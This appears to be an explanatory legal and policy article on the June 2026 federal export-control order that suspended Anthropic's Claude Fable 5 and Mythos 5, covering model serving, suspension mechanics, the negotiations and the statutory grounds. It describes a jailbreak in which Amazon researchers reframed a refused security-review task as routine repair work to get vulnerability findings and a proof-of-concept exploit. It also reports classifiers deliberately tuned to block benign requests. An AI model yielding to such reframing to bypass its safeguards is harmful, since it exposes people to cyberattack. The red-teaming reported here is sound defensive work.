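# Federal suspension of a frontier AI model, and the legal ways to lift it

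## How a model in use can be switched off, and what can restore it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few other companies build most of them. These companies usually keep the model itself and sell access to it, so customers send requests over the internet and receive answers. A government that wants to stop people using such a model can order the company to cut off access, since customers have no copy to seize. A suspension order is a binding government or court instruction that stops or limits access to a model already in use.

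In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to cut off two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It lifted the order 18 days later. According to the legal commentary cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), officials had previously enforced export controls only against shipments of chips or transfers of models, not against access to a model that was already running.

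### How companies serve a model

Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. To offer it commercially, the developer loads the weights onto its own servers or those of a cloud company, which may also sell access to its customers. Users send requests through an app or an API, an interface that lets one piece of software use another. The developer's systems check the user's account and often screen the request with a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. The servers then run the model and return its answer. Under this arrangement, called remote access, users receive the model's output but not its weights.

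Several products can use the same weights. *The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on injunctions and AI, reports that Fable 5, the public version, was the same model as Mythos 5. Fable's classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos had some of those safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Anyone drafting an order therefore has to decide whether it targets a product name, a set of safeguards or the weights.

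A business may use a model through its sales platform, code-management tools or an automated agent, as well as through individual logins, and some of these integrations adopt the newest model without anyone choosing it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to check model names, aliases and fallback settings, and to find out whether a vendor was still routing requests to a suspended model through a secondary platform.

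According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a model that customers use remotely through a commercial interface can disappear by administrative order at any time, without notice and usually without a contractual remedy. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) acknowledges that a developer that publishes its weights, or loses them in a leak, cannot shut down the systems that other people build on them. Governments can't do much better. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose control of advanced AI, rates it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster of chips, because frontier models are relatively small. The discussion below assumes that the weights are still in a few known places.

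### What an order can command

*Deployment Corrections* (2023) describes how a developer can respond when it discovers that its model is dangerous: it can restrict who uses the model, how often they call it, what it can do, or what it is used for, or it can shut the model down. By 2026 companies had written some of these measures into their terms. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy has its Safeguards Team escalate from throttling a customer to suspending and then terminating the account. A government or court can order the same steps, or go further and make the company give up or destroy the model's weights.

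| What the order commands | Who has to act | How access comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer requests or features | The developer | The developer resets the limits |
| Approved users only | The developer, any cloud company that resells access, and whoever vets applicants | The list of users grows, or the developer drops it |
| Exclusion by country or nationality | The developer, cloud resellers, and business customers with foreign staff | The developer and its customers reopen the blocked accounts |
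| Full withdrawal | The developer and every cloud company serving the model | The developer puts the same weights back into service |
| Weights preserved but locked away | Everyone with a copy, and a custodian | The custodian releases the weights or the key to them |
| Deletion | Everyone with a copy | It does not; the developer can only train another model |

A developer can impose the mildest restrictions by changing settings. It can cap each user's prompts per hour or have its classifiers block more subjects. Most customers can keep using the model, but a cap that doesn't affect someone drafting letters may stop an automated agent that makes thousands of calls.

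A list of approved users involves parties besides the developer, because someone has to decide who qualifies and the cloud company may have its own controls. *Beyond Training* notes that Google's Vertex AI applies special consent-and-revocation procedures to certain models, including Claude Mythos and Fable. If an order names only the developer, how well it works on the cloud company's customers depends on how much control the developer kept in the hosting contract.

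Excluding users by nationality seems moderate but is probably the hardest restriction to carry out, and an order to do so can have a much harsher effect than its wording requires. Excluding them by country is easier because a service can check where a connection comes from. Older export rules for encryption software rely on similar checks. A company offering certain programs for download has to block foreign government internet addresses, post a notice about export controls and have each recipient acknowledge it. None of these steps establishes anyone's citizenship. A French engineer in Chicago connects from the same office network as American colleagues, and the request may reach the developer under the employer's account with no individual's name on it. In June 2026 Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

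Full withdrawal leaves the model's weights intact. Companies routinely retire old models on a published timetable, with notice to customers who have built products on them, but a suspension order can require withdrawal without that notice. *Deployment Corrections* argued for having milder measures ready, partly because users come to depend on a newly deployed model, and a developer whose only option is a full shutdown will face pressure from customers and shareholders not to act at all. Restoring the model is technically simple, but it does not bring back customers who have meanwhile rebuilt their software around a competitor.

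An order to lock the weights away covers the model file as well as the service. The developer may no longer load the model onto its servers, even for its own research, and a custodian keeps the weights intact. The custodian is whoever physically or cryptographically controls the weights, which could be the developer itself under a court's instructions, a cloud host, or a neutral third party holding them in escrow until agreed conditions are met. The weak point of such an order is that other copies may exist. *The Closing Window* warns that even where a developer has shared weights with only a limited group, it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied them further.

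Deletion has the same weakness, but the worse problem is that striking down the order won't restore a file the developer has already deleted. A developer that expects to win its case therefore has a strong reason to ask for the order to be paused before it deletes anything.

Vacating an order is different from restoring access to a model. When a court *vacates* an order, the order loses its legal force, but it is the company that *suspends* or *restores* access. An order is often vacated and access restored at around the same time, but a company may keep a model offline for longer so that it can fix the safeguards first, and some users may get access back while the order still stands.

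### Export control, the power behind the June order

The US government divides export control mainly among three departments. The Treasury runs economic sanctions, the State Department controls weapons, and the Commerce Department controls "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). Commercial AI falls mostly under Commerce, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is in charge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives BIS its power, and BIS issues the detailed rules under that statute, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

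These regulations cover many items but require a license for relatively few. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which defines their scope, nearly every item in the United States is "subject to the EAR", as is nearly every item of US origin anywhere in the world. Published software is an exception, so on a natural reading neither BIS nor the developer has power over weights that anyone can already download. An item that is subject to the EAR needs a license, which is BIS's permission for a particular export, only when another provision requires one. Often that provision is an entry on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of sensitive items, and sometimes it is a rule about who will use the item and for what purpose.

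BIS can therefore add a license requirement to a product that has been on sale for months. If it does this to a program, customers keep the copies they have, but under the rule on software keys, the seller needs a license before it can send the next key. Software keys are codes that unlock a program or renew a customer's right to use it.

An export is ordinarily a shipment or transmission out of the country. The EAR also treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a *deemed export*. Letting the person inspect material counts as a release if the inspection reveals the technology or code. BIS determines the person's country by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The rule covers source code (what programmers write) but not object code (what the machine runs). BIS wrote these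 definitions with goods, documents and downloads in mind, and lawyers dispute how far the definitions apply to a model that foreigners use but never receive.

BIS decides license applications under a stated policy, which can matter more than the license requirement. Under a "presumption of denial," BIS rejects nearly all applications. It applied that policy to sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China until January 2026. It then moved to case-by-case review, on condition that an independent laboratory in the United States first test the chips. Exporters still needed a license. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) reports that some lawyers saw the change as opening a path to exports that the old policy had effectively barred.

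BIS's quickest instrument is the *is-informed letter*, which it uses to tell one company that it now needs a license for a named export. The letter takes effect at once, with no public rulemaking. BIS clarified in a rule published in the Federal Register (2008), the government's official journal, that a company may not proceed with a shipment in transit once BIS has informed it that certain end-use or end-user controls require a license.

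Chip makers received is-informed letters before AI developers did. In the week of April 14, 2025, Nvidia and AMD announced new license requirements on AI chips for China, which the law firm Miller Chevalier says BIS appears to have imposed by is-informed letter. The requirements covered Nvidia's H20, a chip developed for the Chinese market after earlier controls shut out the company's stronger products. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reports that, according to Nvidia's securities filing, the government's reason was that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". A letter could therefore close the market for a product designed to comply with the published rules. The law firm HSF Kramer expects BIS to use such letters for new AI models too, and notes that rules made this way are volatile and can be quickly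 reversed.

Companies rarely test such a requirement by ignoring it. In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed exports, twice the value of the transactions and the statutory maximum, according to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

### How an order ends

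A suspension order can end, or stop mattering, in eight ways:

- Expiry: the order carries its own end date and lapses when that date arrives.
- A license or exemption: the order stays in force, but the agency lets particular people or uses past it.
- Rescission: the body that issued the order withdraws it.
- Internal appeal: someone whom the order harms asks a senior official of the same agency to reverse or change it.
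- Preliminary injunction: a court blocks the order while a lawsuit about it goes on.
- Vacatur: a court sets the order aside, usually after finding it unlawful.
- An act of Congress: legislators cancel the order or change the power behind it, as a bill of April 2026 would by sending is-informed letters through interagency review, according to FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026).
- Non-enforcement: the agency leaves the order on the books and announces that it will not act on violations.

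*Part 756* of the EAR gives anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a BIS administrative action 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary who heads the bureau. Regulations and most penalties cannot be appealed this way, but the list of exclusions does not mention is-informed letters, so a company that received one could presumably appeal. It would have to keep complying in the meantime unless the Under Secretary granted a stay. The Under Secretary must decide within "a reasonable time", with no fixed deadline, and the decision is final within the agency. A company that goes to court instead may have to argue against evidence it cannot see, because the same rules let the government show classified material to the judge alone.

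An agency can leave a rule unenforced for a long time without settling whether it still applies. In January 2025 BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and for the weights of certain AI models. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply in full, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, and did not enforce it afterward. But the text stayed in the regulations, and in August 2026 Part 734 still contained a clause extending US control to some model weights produced abroad. BIS removed the classification for weights and most of the rest of the rule only in a new regulation that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm notes that for the 18 months in between, it was unclear which parts of the rule were still in effect, especially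 those that had only codified earlier BIS guidance.

Expiry can also hurt restricted companies when what expires is a pause in the restrictions. In September 2025 BIS extended its controls to firms at least half owned by companies on its restricted lists. Less than two months later, during trade talks with China, it suspended this "Affiliates Rule" until November 10, 2026. Miller Chevalier pointed out in the summer of 2026 that the rule would return without any action by BIS.

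## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday, June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic what appears to have been an is-informed letter, which BIS had earlier used on chip makers. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had been on the market for three days. Within hours, Anthropic cut off every customer's access to both models, and nobody regained access to either for two weeks.

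### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differed only in their safeguards and their users. According to Anthropic's launch announcement of June 9, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), classifiers screened Fable for dangerous requests and for attempts to extract the model's abilities to train a competitor. They diverted flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, but they still triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, Fable performed about as well as Mythos.

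Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards off, to members of Project Glasswing, which it had started in April so that defenders could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers exploited them. The company had kept the first Mythos model from the public because it could find unknown flaws and chain them into a complete attack without human help. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability.

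Anthropic's case for releasing Fable to the public therefore rested on its safeguards. Before the launch, outsiders in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would let a user work as if the safeguards were absent, and found none. The UK institute made some progress toward one in a short first session. Anthropic disclosed this at launch and said that ruling out such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time, and partly for that purpose it began keeping customers' traffic on these models for 30 days.

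*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told officials the release date several times and nobody objected. A person close to the company made a stronger claim to Reuters, saying the government had approved the release. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side.

Trust between Anthropic and the national security agencies was already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post account of a dispute over access to Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. SK Telecom, which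 some news reports named as the firm, denied any link to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. If so, at least one agency already wanted the controls when the administration received the jailbreak report.

### From Amazon's tests to the letter

The report came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models through its cloud. Amazon's researchers found a way to make Fable do security work that it was supposed to refuse, and the company told Anthropic. It is unclear why they were testing Fable. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that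 it doesn't share the details.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, he also said that the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

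The two sides describe Friday differently. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. On one call, Bessent told him he was making a bad decision, according to the Politico account that Nolan cites.

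David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, gave the administration's version on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration then "reluctantly" imposed the export control.

In both accounts, officials asked for a withdrawal before they used any legal power, and Anthropic kept the models running. The accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. This affects how to interpret the choice Sacks described, because a developer can switch off a model in 90 minutes but can hardly retrain and test a safety classifier in that time. On June 30, Anthropic announced a classifier that blocked the technique.

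### What Lutnick required

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. The Commerce Department did not publish it, but Bloomberg and Reuters obtained copies. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Lutnick told Amodei that Anthropic needed a license before exporting the two models "to any destination worldwide", or to any foreign person wherever located. The requirement covered reexports from one foreign country to another, transfers within a foreign country, and deemed exports inside the United States, and would last "until further notice". Lutnick explained how to apply for a license and warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

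Under export-control rules, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. That included Anthropic's engineers on work visas, so the company could not lawfully let them work with its newest model without a license.

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that he invoked the department's power under ECRA to control emerging technologies essential to national security. It cites an export-control expert who said the department had never used that power before. Bloomberg's reporters read the same letter and wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named a category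 of risk but gave no facts showing that these models posed it. Anthropic also complained on the night of the order that the letter contained no specific details.

Neither agency's account of the letter mentions a jailbreak. The public knows that a jailbreak was a reason for the order from Sacks's posts, unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, and Anthropic's account of what the government had told it. Because of this discrepancy, Anthropic had to work out what would satisfy the department. Blocking one technique would address Sacks's complaint, but it would not obviously address a concern that foreign intelligence services might obtain the models another way.

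Four House members, two from each party, pressed Lutnick on this in a June 18 letter published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026). They understood the order to be an is-informed letter under section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which covers military-intelligence uses. They requested the factual basis of that finding and the technical evaluations behind it, and asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They also asked what criteria would lead the department to rescind the requirement and who in the administration would decide. There is a separate dispute over whether the law allowed such an order for a model that customers use remotely.

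### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick's letter left Americans free to use both models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of the episode, says the company suspended access for everyone anyway because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its existing block on access from China could not identify foreigners inside the United States.

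Anthropic had one evening to act. With some months' notice, it could perhaps have checked users' passports and kept access open for verified Americans. If using the model counted as an export, as the company evidently assumed, every request it answered from an unverified account could be a violation carrying criminal penalties. Anthropic also could not realistically apply for licenses to cover a product that it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It therefore turned the models off for all users, who had lost access by about 10 p.m.

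Anthropic knew which organizations had Mythos 5, but it would still have had to check the staff of each one, because those organizations also employ foreign nationals. When the Commerce Department restored access for some of them on June 26, it avoided the need for these checks by exempting listed organizations as a whole, including for deemed exports, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

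The order also affected the people who might have repaired the safeguards. Rozenshtein, a law professor, points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that even a narrower control on the weights alone could have barred some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Officials had asked for a full shutdown, so the worldwide effect of the order was not purely an accident of drafting. According to the Anthropic source, they demanded at 1 p.m. that the company take both models down altogether, and Sacks confirmed that withdrawal was one of the two things they had asked for. The order applied only to foreigners, but it had the same result by evening.

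Lutnick addressed the order only to Anthropic, but companies that resold or built on its models also lost access to the suspended ones. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable access on their clouds after the order ended. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable in every version of Copilot, its programming assistant, after the news that evening, while older Claude models continued to work. At the software company GitLab, everyone who tried to use Fable in the chat assistant got an error message until engineers deployed a fix that removed the model, according to the incident report *2026-06-13* (2026). Users could meanwhile select another model manually.

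Anthropic had planned to include Fable in subscribers' plans at no extra charge until June 22, but they had it for less than four days. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that other countries can shut off infrastructure they control.

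### How dangerous was the bypass?

Sacks described the flaw as grave, saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails that separate the consumer product from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. In posts that Rozenshtein quotes, he wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put continued sales of the consumer model ahead of safety. He denied that the order was related to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

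A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another official told Axios that only Anthropic had received an order because no other company's model surpassed the bar that Mythos had set, and that any model that reached it would have to go through the administration before release.

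Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence the government had for this. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. Without further evidence, the claim adds little to the case for the order.

Some outside observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. The company had spent months telling the public how dangerous Mythos was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote, "Eventually a government takes you at your word."

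Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, called the order a misunderstanding. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have similar narrow gaps, so no company could release a model if one such gap were enough to recall it.

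The fullest outside description of Amazon's work comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. Anthropic had shared the research paper with her privately before the order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems. It complied when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work, and they then turned its output into test scripts by hand, in several steps.

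Moussouris considers this the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders, whose work is finding flaws, patching them and checking the patches. She thought that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defense. Anthropic later blocked the technique, but acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless coding requests.

An attacker can also learn from a repair, since a model has to locate a flaw before it can patch it. People familiar with Amazon's concerns described something slightly closer to offense than Moussouris did. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), they said the jailbreak let Fable write "proofs of concept", programs that demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable. Both security teams and attackers routinely write these. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only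 identifying vulnerabilities, but on June 30 the company confirmed that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

By then Anthropic had run comparison tests. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable had found in Amazon's report. Anthropic tried the single exploit demonstration on eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could reproduce it. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

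Anthropic also explained why Fable had refused the original request, even though the company considered the task harmless. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and it made that margin wider for Fable than for any earlier model. Anthropic said the Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards only for requests within that margin. It added that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

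These tests are Anthropic's own, but they are specific, and they make it hard to argue that what Amazon demonstrated was uniquely dangerous. They are weaker evidence about what other people could have done with the technique, because Amazon's researchers worked with flaws they already knew about. A skeptical official would want to know whether the same approach, tried on unfamiliar code, could get Fable to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic reported no such experiment in its June 30 account.

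Officials judged the model by what it could do without its safeguards, and by that measure any hole in them was alarming. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it let a user do that other tools did not. Anthropic's measure seems the better guide to how much harm the jailbreak could cause. The officials' measure is a reason to worry about the next jailbreak, but that worry applied equally on the day of release, when by Anthropic's account the government had raised no objection.

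### The open letter

Over the weekend Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, organized an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. It had more than 40 signatures by Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 by Tuesday. Moussouris and the computer scientist Paul Vixie signed, as did the chief executive of the security company Sophos and security professionals from Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Zoom.

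The signers conceded that Mythos-class models "are quite good at finding flaws and weaponizing exploits" but denied that the models were unique in this. They wrote that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year, and that security teams were already using other models, some of them open-source, for the same work. They called it dangerous to take the best tool away from defenders while Chinese models were improving rapidly. They also said that Fable's protections had been so aggressive that security professionals joked about them on launch day.

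Moussouris said at the time that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper, and that the other signers of the letter had not. The letter is good evidence of how much defenders valued the models and of what competing models could do, but it can't independently confirm what Amazon found. Her own assessment carries more weight, although Anthropic chose her to make it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

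Moussouris's involvement irritated the White House for reasons unrelated to whether she had described the paper correctly. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". The source added that it had not helped when Chris Krebs, whom Trump had fired as head of the federal cybersecurity agency, vouched for her analysis.

### Two weeks of talks

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. On Monday they met officials, including Cairncross, at the Commerce Department, while Lutnick held regular calls with the company. Sacks had written that the problem "should be easily resolved" and that it was up to Anthropic to act next. Herrera and Nolan report that this round of talks had ended in an impasse by Tuesday, with the controls still in place.

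Part of the problem was that nobody had said publicly what a resolution would require. According to press accounts, officials were insisting on guardrails that no one could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that an "attitude fix" could be enough, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A company can't easily show that it has met either condition.

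On Wednesday, June 17, Amodei and Trump sat at the same table at the G7 summit in France, but no announcement followed. The next day Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore both models and develop a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak poses a serious danger. An Anthropic executive told reporters in Seoul that the company was "very confident" the models would return in the coming days.

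The talks continued daily, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), which senators sent that August, notes that the department and the company negotiated the outcome out of public view. Anthropic kept both models offline for all customers through Thursday, June 25. On Friday, Lutnick wrote to the company again, and trusted partners on a list regained access to Mythos 5.

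## Whether export-control law covers access to a model

Lutnick's letter required a license before any "export" of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic treated every prompt from a foreigner as an export. Lawyers disagree about whether such a prompt is an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as applying laws about transfers of sensitive technology to the "mere usage" of a model.

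Mayer Brown's client note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the letter's two legal grounds: a section of ECRA on emerging technology, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), and a section of the EAR on foreign military intelligence, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b). Both let the department require a license only for exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. If answering a prompt is none of these, neither section covers ordinary users, however dangerous the model is.

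### Emerging technology: § 4817

Under subsection (a) of Section 4817 of the U.S. Code (*Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*), the President must set up a regular process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify technologies that are essential to national security and not already covered by certain existing controls. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect American developers, and whether controls would slow the technology's spread. The process must also include a public "notice and comment period".

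Under subsection (b)(1), the Commerce Secretary controls exports of "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The Secretary may use interim controls, such as "informing a person that a license is required for export".

The wording about informing a person helps the department, because it describes an is-informed letter. Congress clearly expected Commerce to send such letters under this section. But the wording about identified technology is a problem for the department, because on a natural reading the agencies first identify a technology together, and Commerce can then control it by letter while it prepares a regulation. *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), published by the law firm Akin Gump a month after ECRA became law, also read the section as requiring an interagency process to identify these technologies.

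The department could answer that an interim control is useless if it has to wait for public comment, since an adversary could obtain the technology in the meantime. This is a fair point about policy, but it would make the words "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" superfluous. An interim control could still cover the months between identifying a technology and finishing the regulation. The department would have a better argument if the agencies had already identified a broader category that includes these two models, but press accounts of the letter describe no such finding.

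The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on June 18 raised this problem in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process before it treated the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what allowed it to skip the process. They cited § 4817(b)(2)(B) for the requirement, but the notice-and-comment rule is in § 4817(a)(2)(C). The paragraph they cited is still relevant because it requires the Secretary to consider which countries already face restrictions, and who will use the technology, when deciding how strict a control should be, and Lutnick's letter treated Canada the same as China.

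According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and that no such review was required. For is-informed letters, he said, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for licenses. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review license applications, but Kessler was right that nothing in § 4817 requires them to sign off on a letter.

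But reviewing a license is a different procedure from identifying a technology, and Kessler's answer makes the § 4817 ground harder to defend. If no interagency process took place in the three days between the models' release and the order, the agencies can't have used one to identify these models, so the department needs an earlier finding that covers them.

Kessler also denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said it came from an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

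ECRA contains a more general power to send is-informed letters, § 4813(a)(15), which does not depend on identifying an emerging technology. The House members also asked about this power. The department could use it to defend the form of the June order without relying on § 4817, but it too is a power to require licenses for exports.

### Military intelligence: § 744.22

The other ground comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. Section 744.22(b) lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR, but only if BIS sees an "unacceptable risk" that the item will go to a military-intelligence use or user connected with certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus countries under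 the strictest US controls, such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

This ground avoids the problem with § 4817, because BIS can act without an interagency process. The item also doesn't have to be on the Commerce Control List. But the definitions are narrow. A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. A military-intelligence *use* means developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of such an organization. If a GRU officer asked Fable to find flaws in a hospital's software, the request might not count as a military-intelligence use, but the restriction would still apply because the officer is a covered user.

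It is harder to explain how a rule about ten or so countries can support a worldwide license requirement, and the best explanation is diversion. The section covers military-intelligence users "wherever located", and the GRU could open an account through a front company in Toronto. A chip maker at least has a delivery address to investigate, while an AI company may have only an email address and a payment card. If Anthropic cannot tell which foreign accounts are fronts, the risk exists in every country. Mayer Brown thinks public reports of the models' hacking abilities provide a factual basis for the finding of an unacceptable risk.

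The argument is too broad, though, because almost any online product could end up with a foreign intelligence service in this way, and the list of countries would then no longer limit anything. It is also hard to describe every export to every foreigner as "specific exports". Lutnick's letter also left American accounts open, even though the GRU could just as easily use one through an American front company.

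Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has usually sent is-informed letters about particular business partners, such as Chinese buyers of chip-making equipment who may be involved in weapons programs. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds § 744.22 an odd basis for an order against all foreigners and adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

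The choice of section also affected how BIS would review license applications. According to News Times, the letter called for an "individually-validated license". Under § 744.22(e), BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, and applicants must describe every military-intelligence use or user they know about. An applicant seeking a license for a hospital in Toronto would have had none to describe, but BIS would still have presumed denial.

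The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has another power that fits remote access better but covers far fewer people. ECRA requires the President to control Americans' activities connected with foreign military intelligence services, as well as exports, and BIS wrote rules to implement this in January 2021. These controls on activities can cover a service even when nothing is exported. The department could perhaps have used them to forbid Anthropic from serving military-intelligence users. It could hardly have used them to shut out the hospital, and they were not among the two grounds that Mayer Brown lists.

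### What counts as a release

The Bureau of Industry and Security redefined "export" and "release" in its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a year after proposing the changes. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce and State Departments Revise Technology Export Definitions*, a release now requires a company to have "actually revealed" controlled information. A foreigner who glimpses an item, or has only "theoretical or potential access" to it, has not necessarily received an export.

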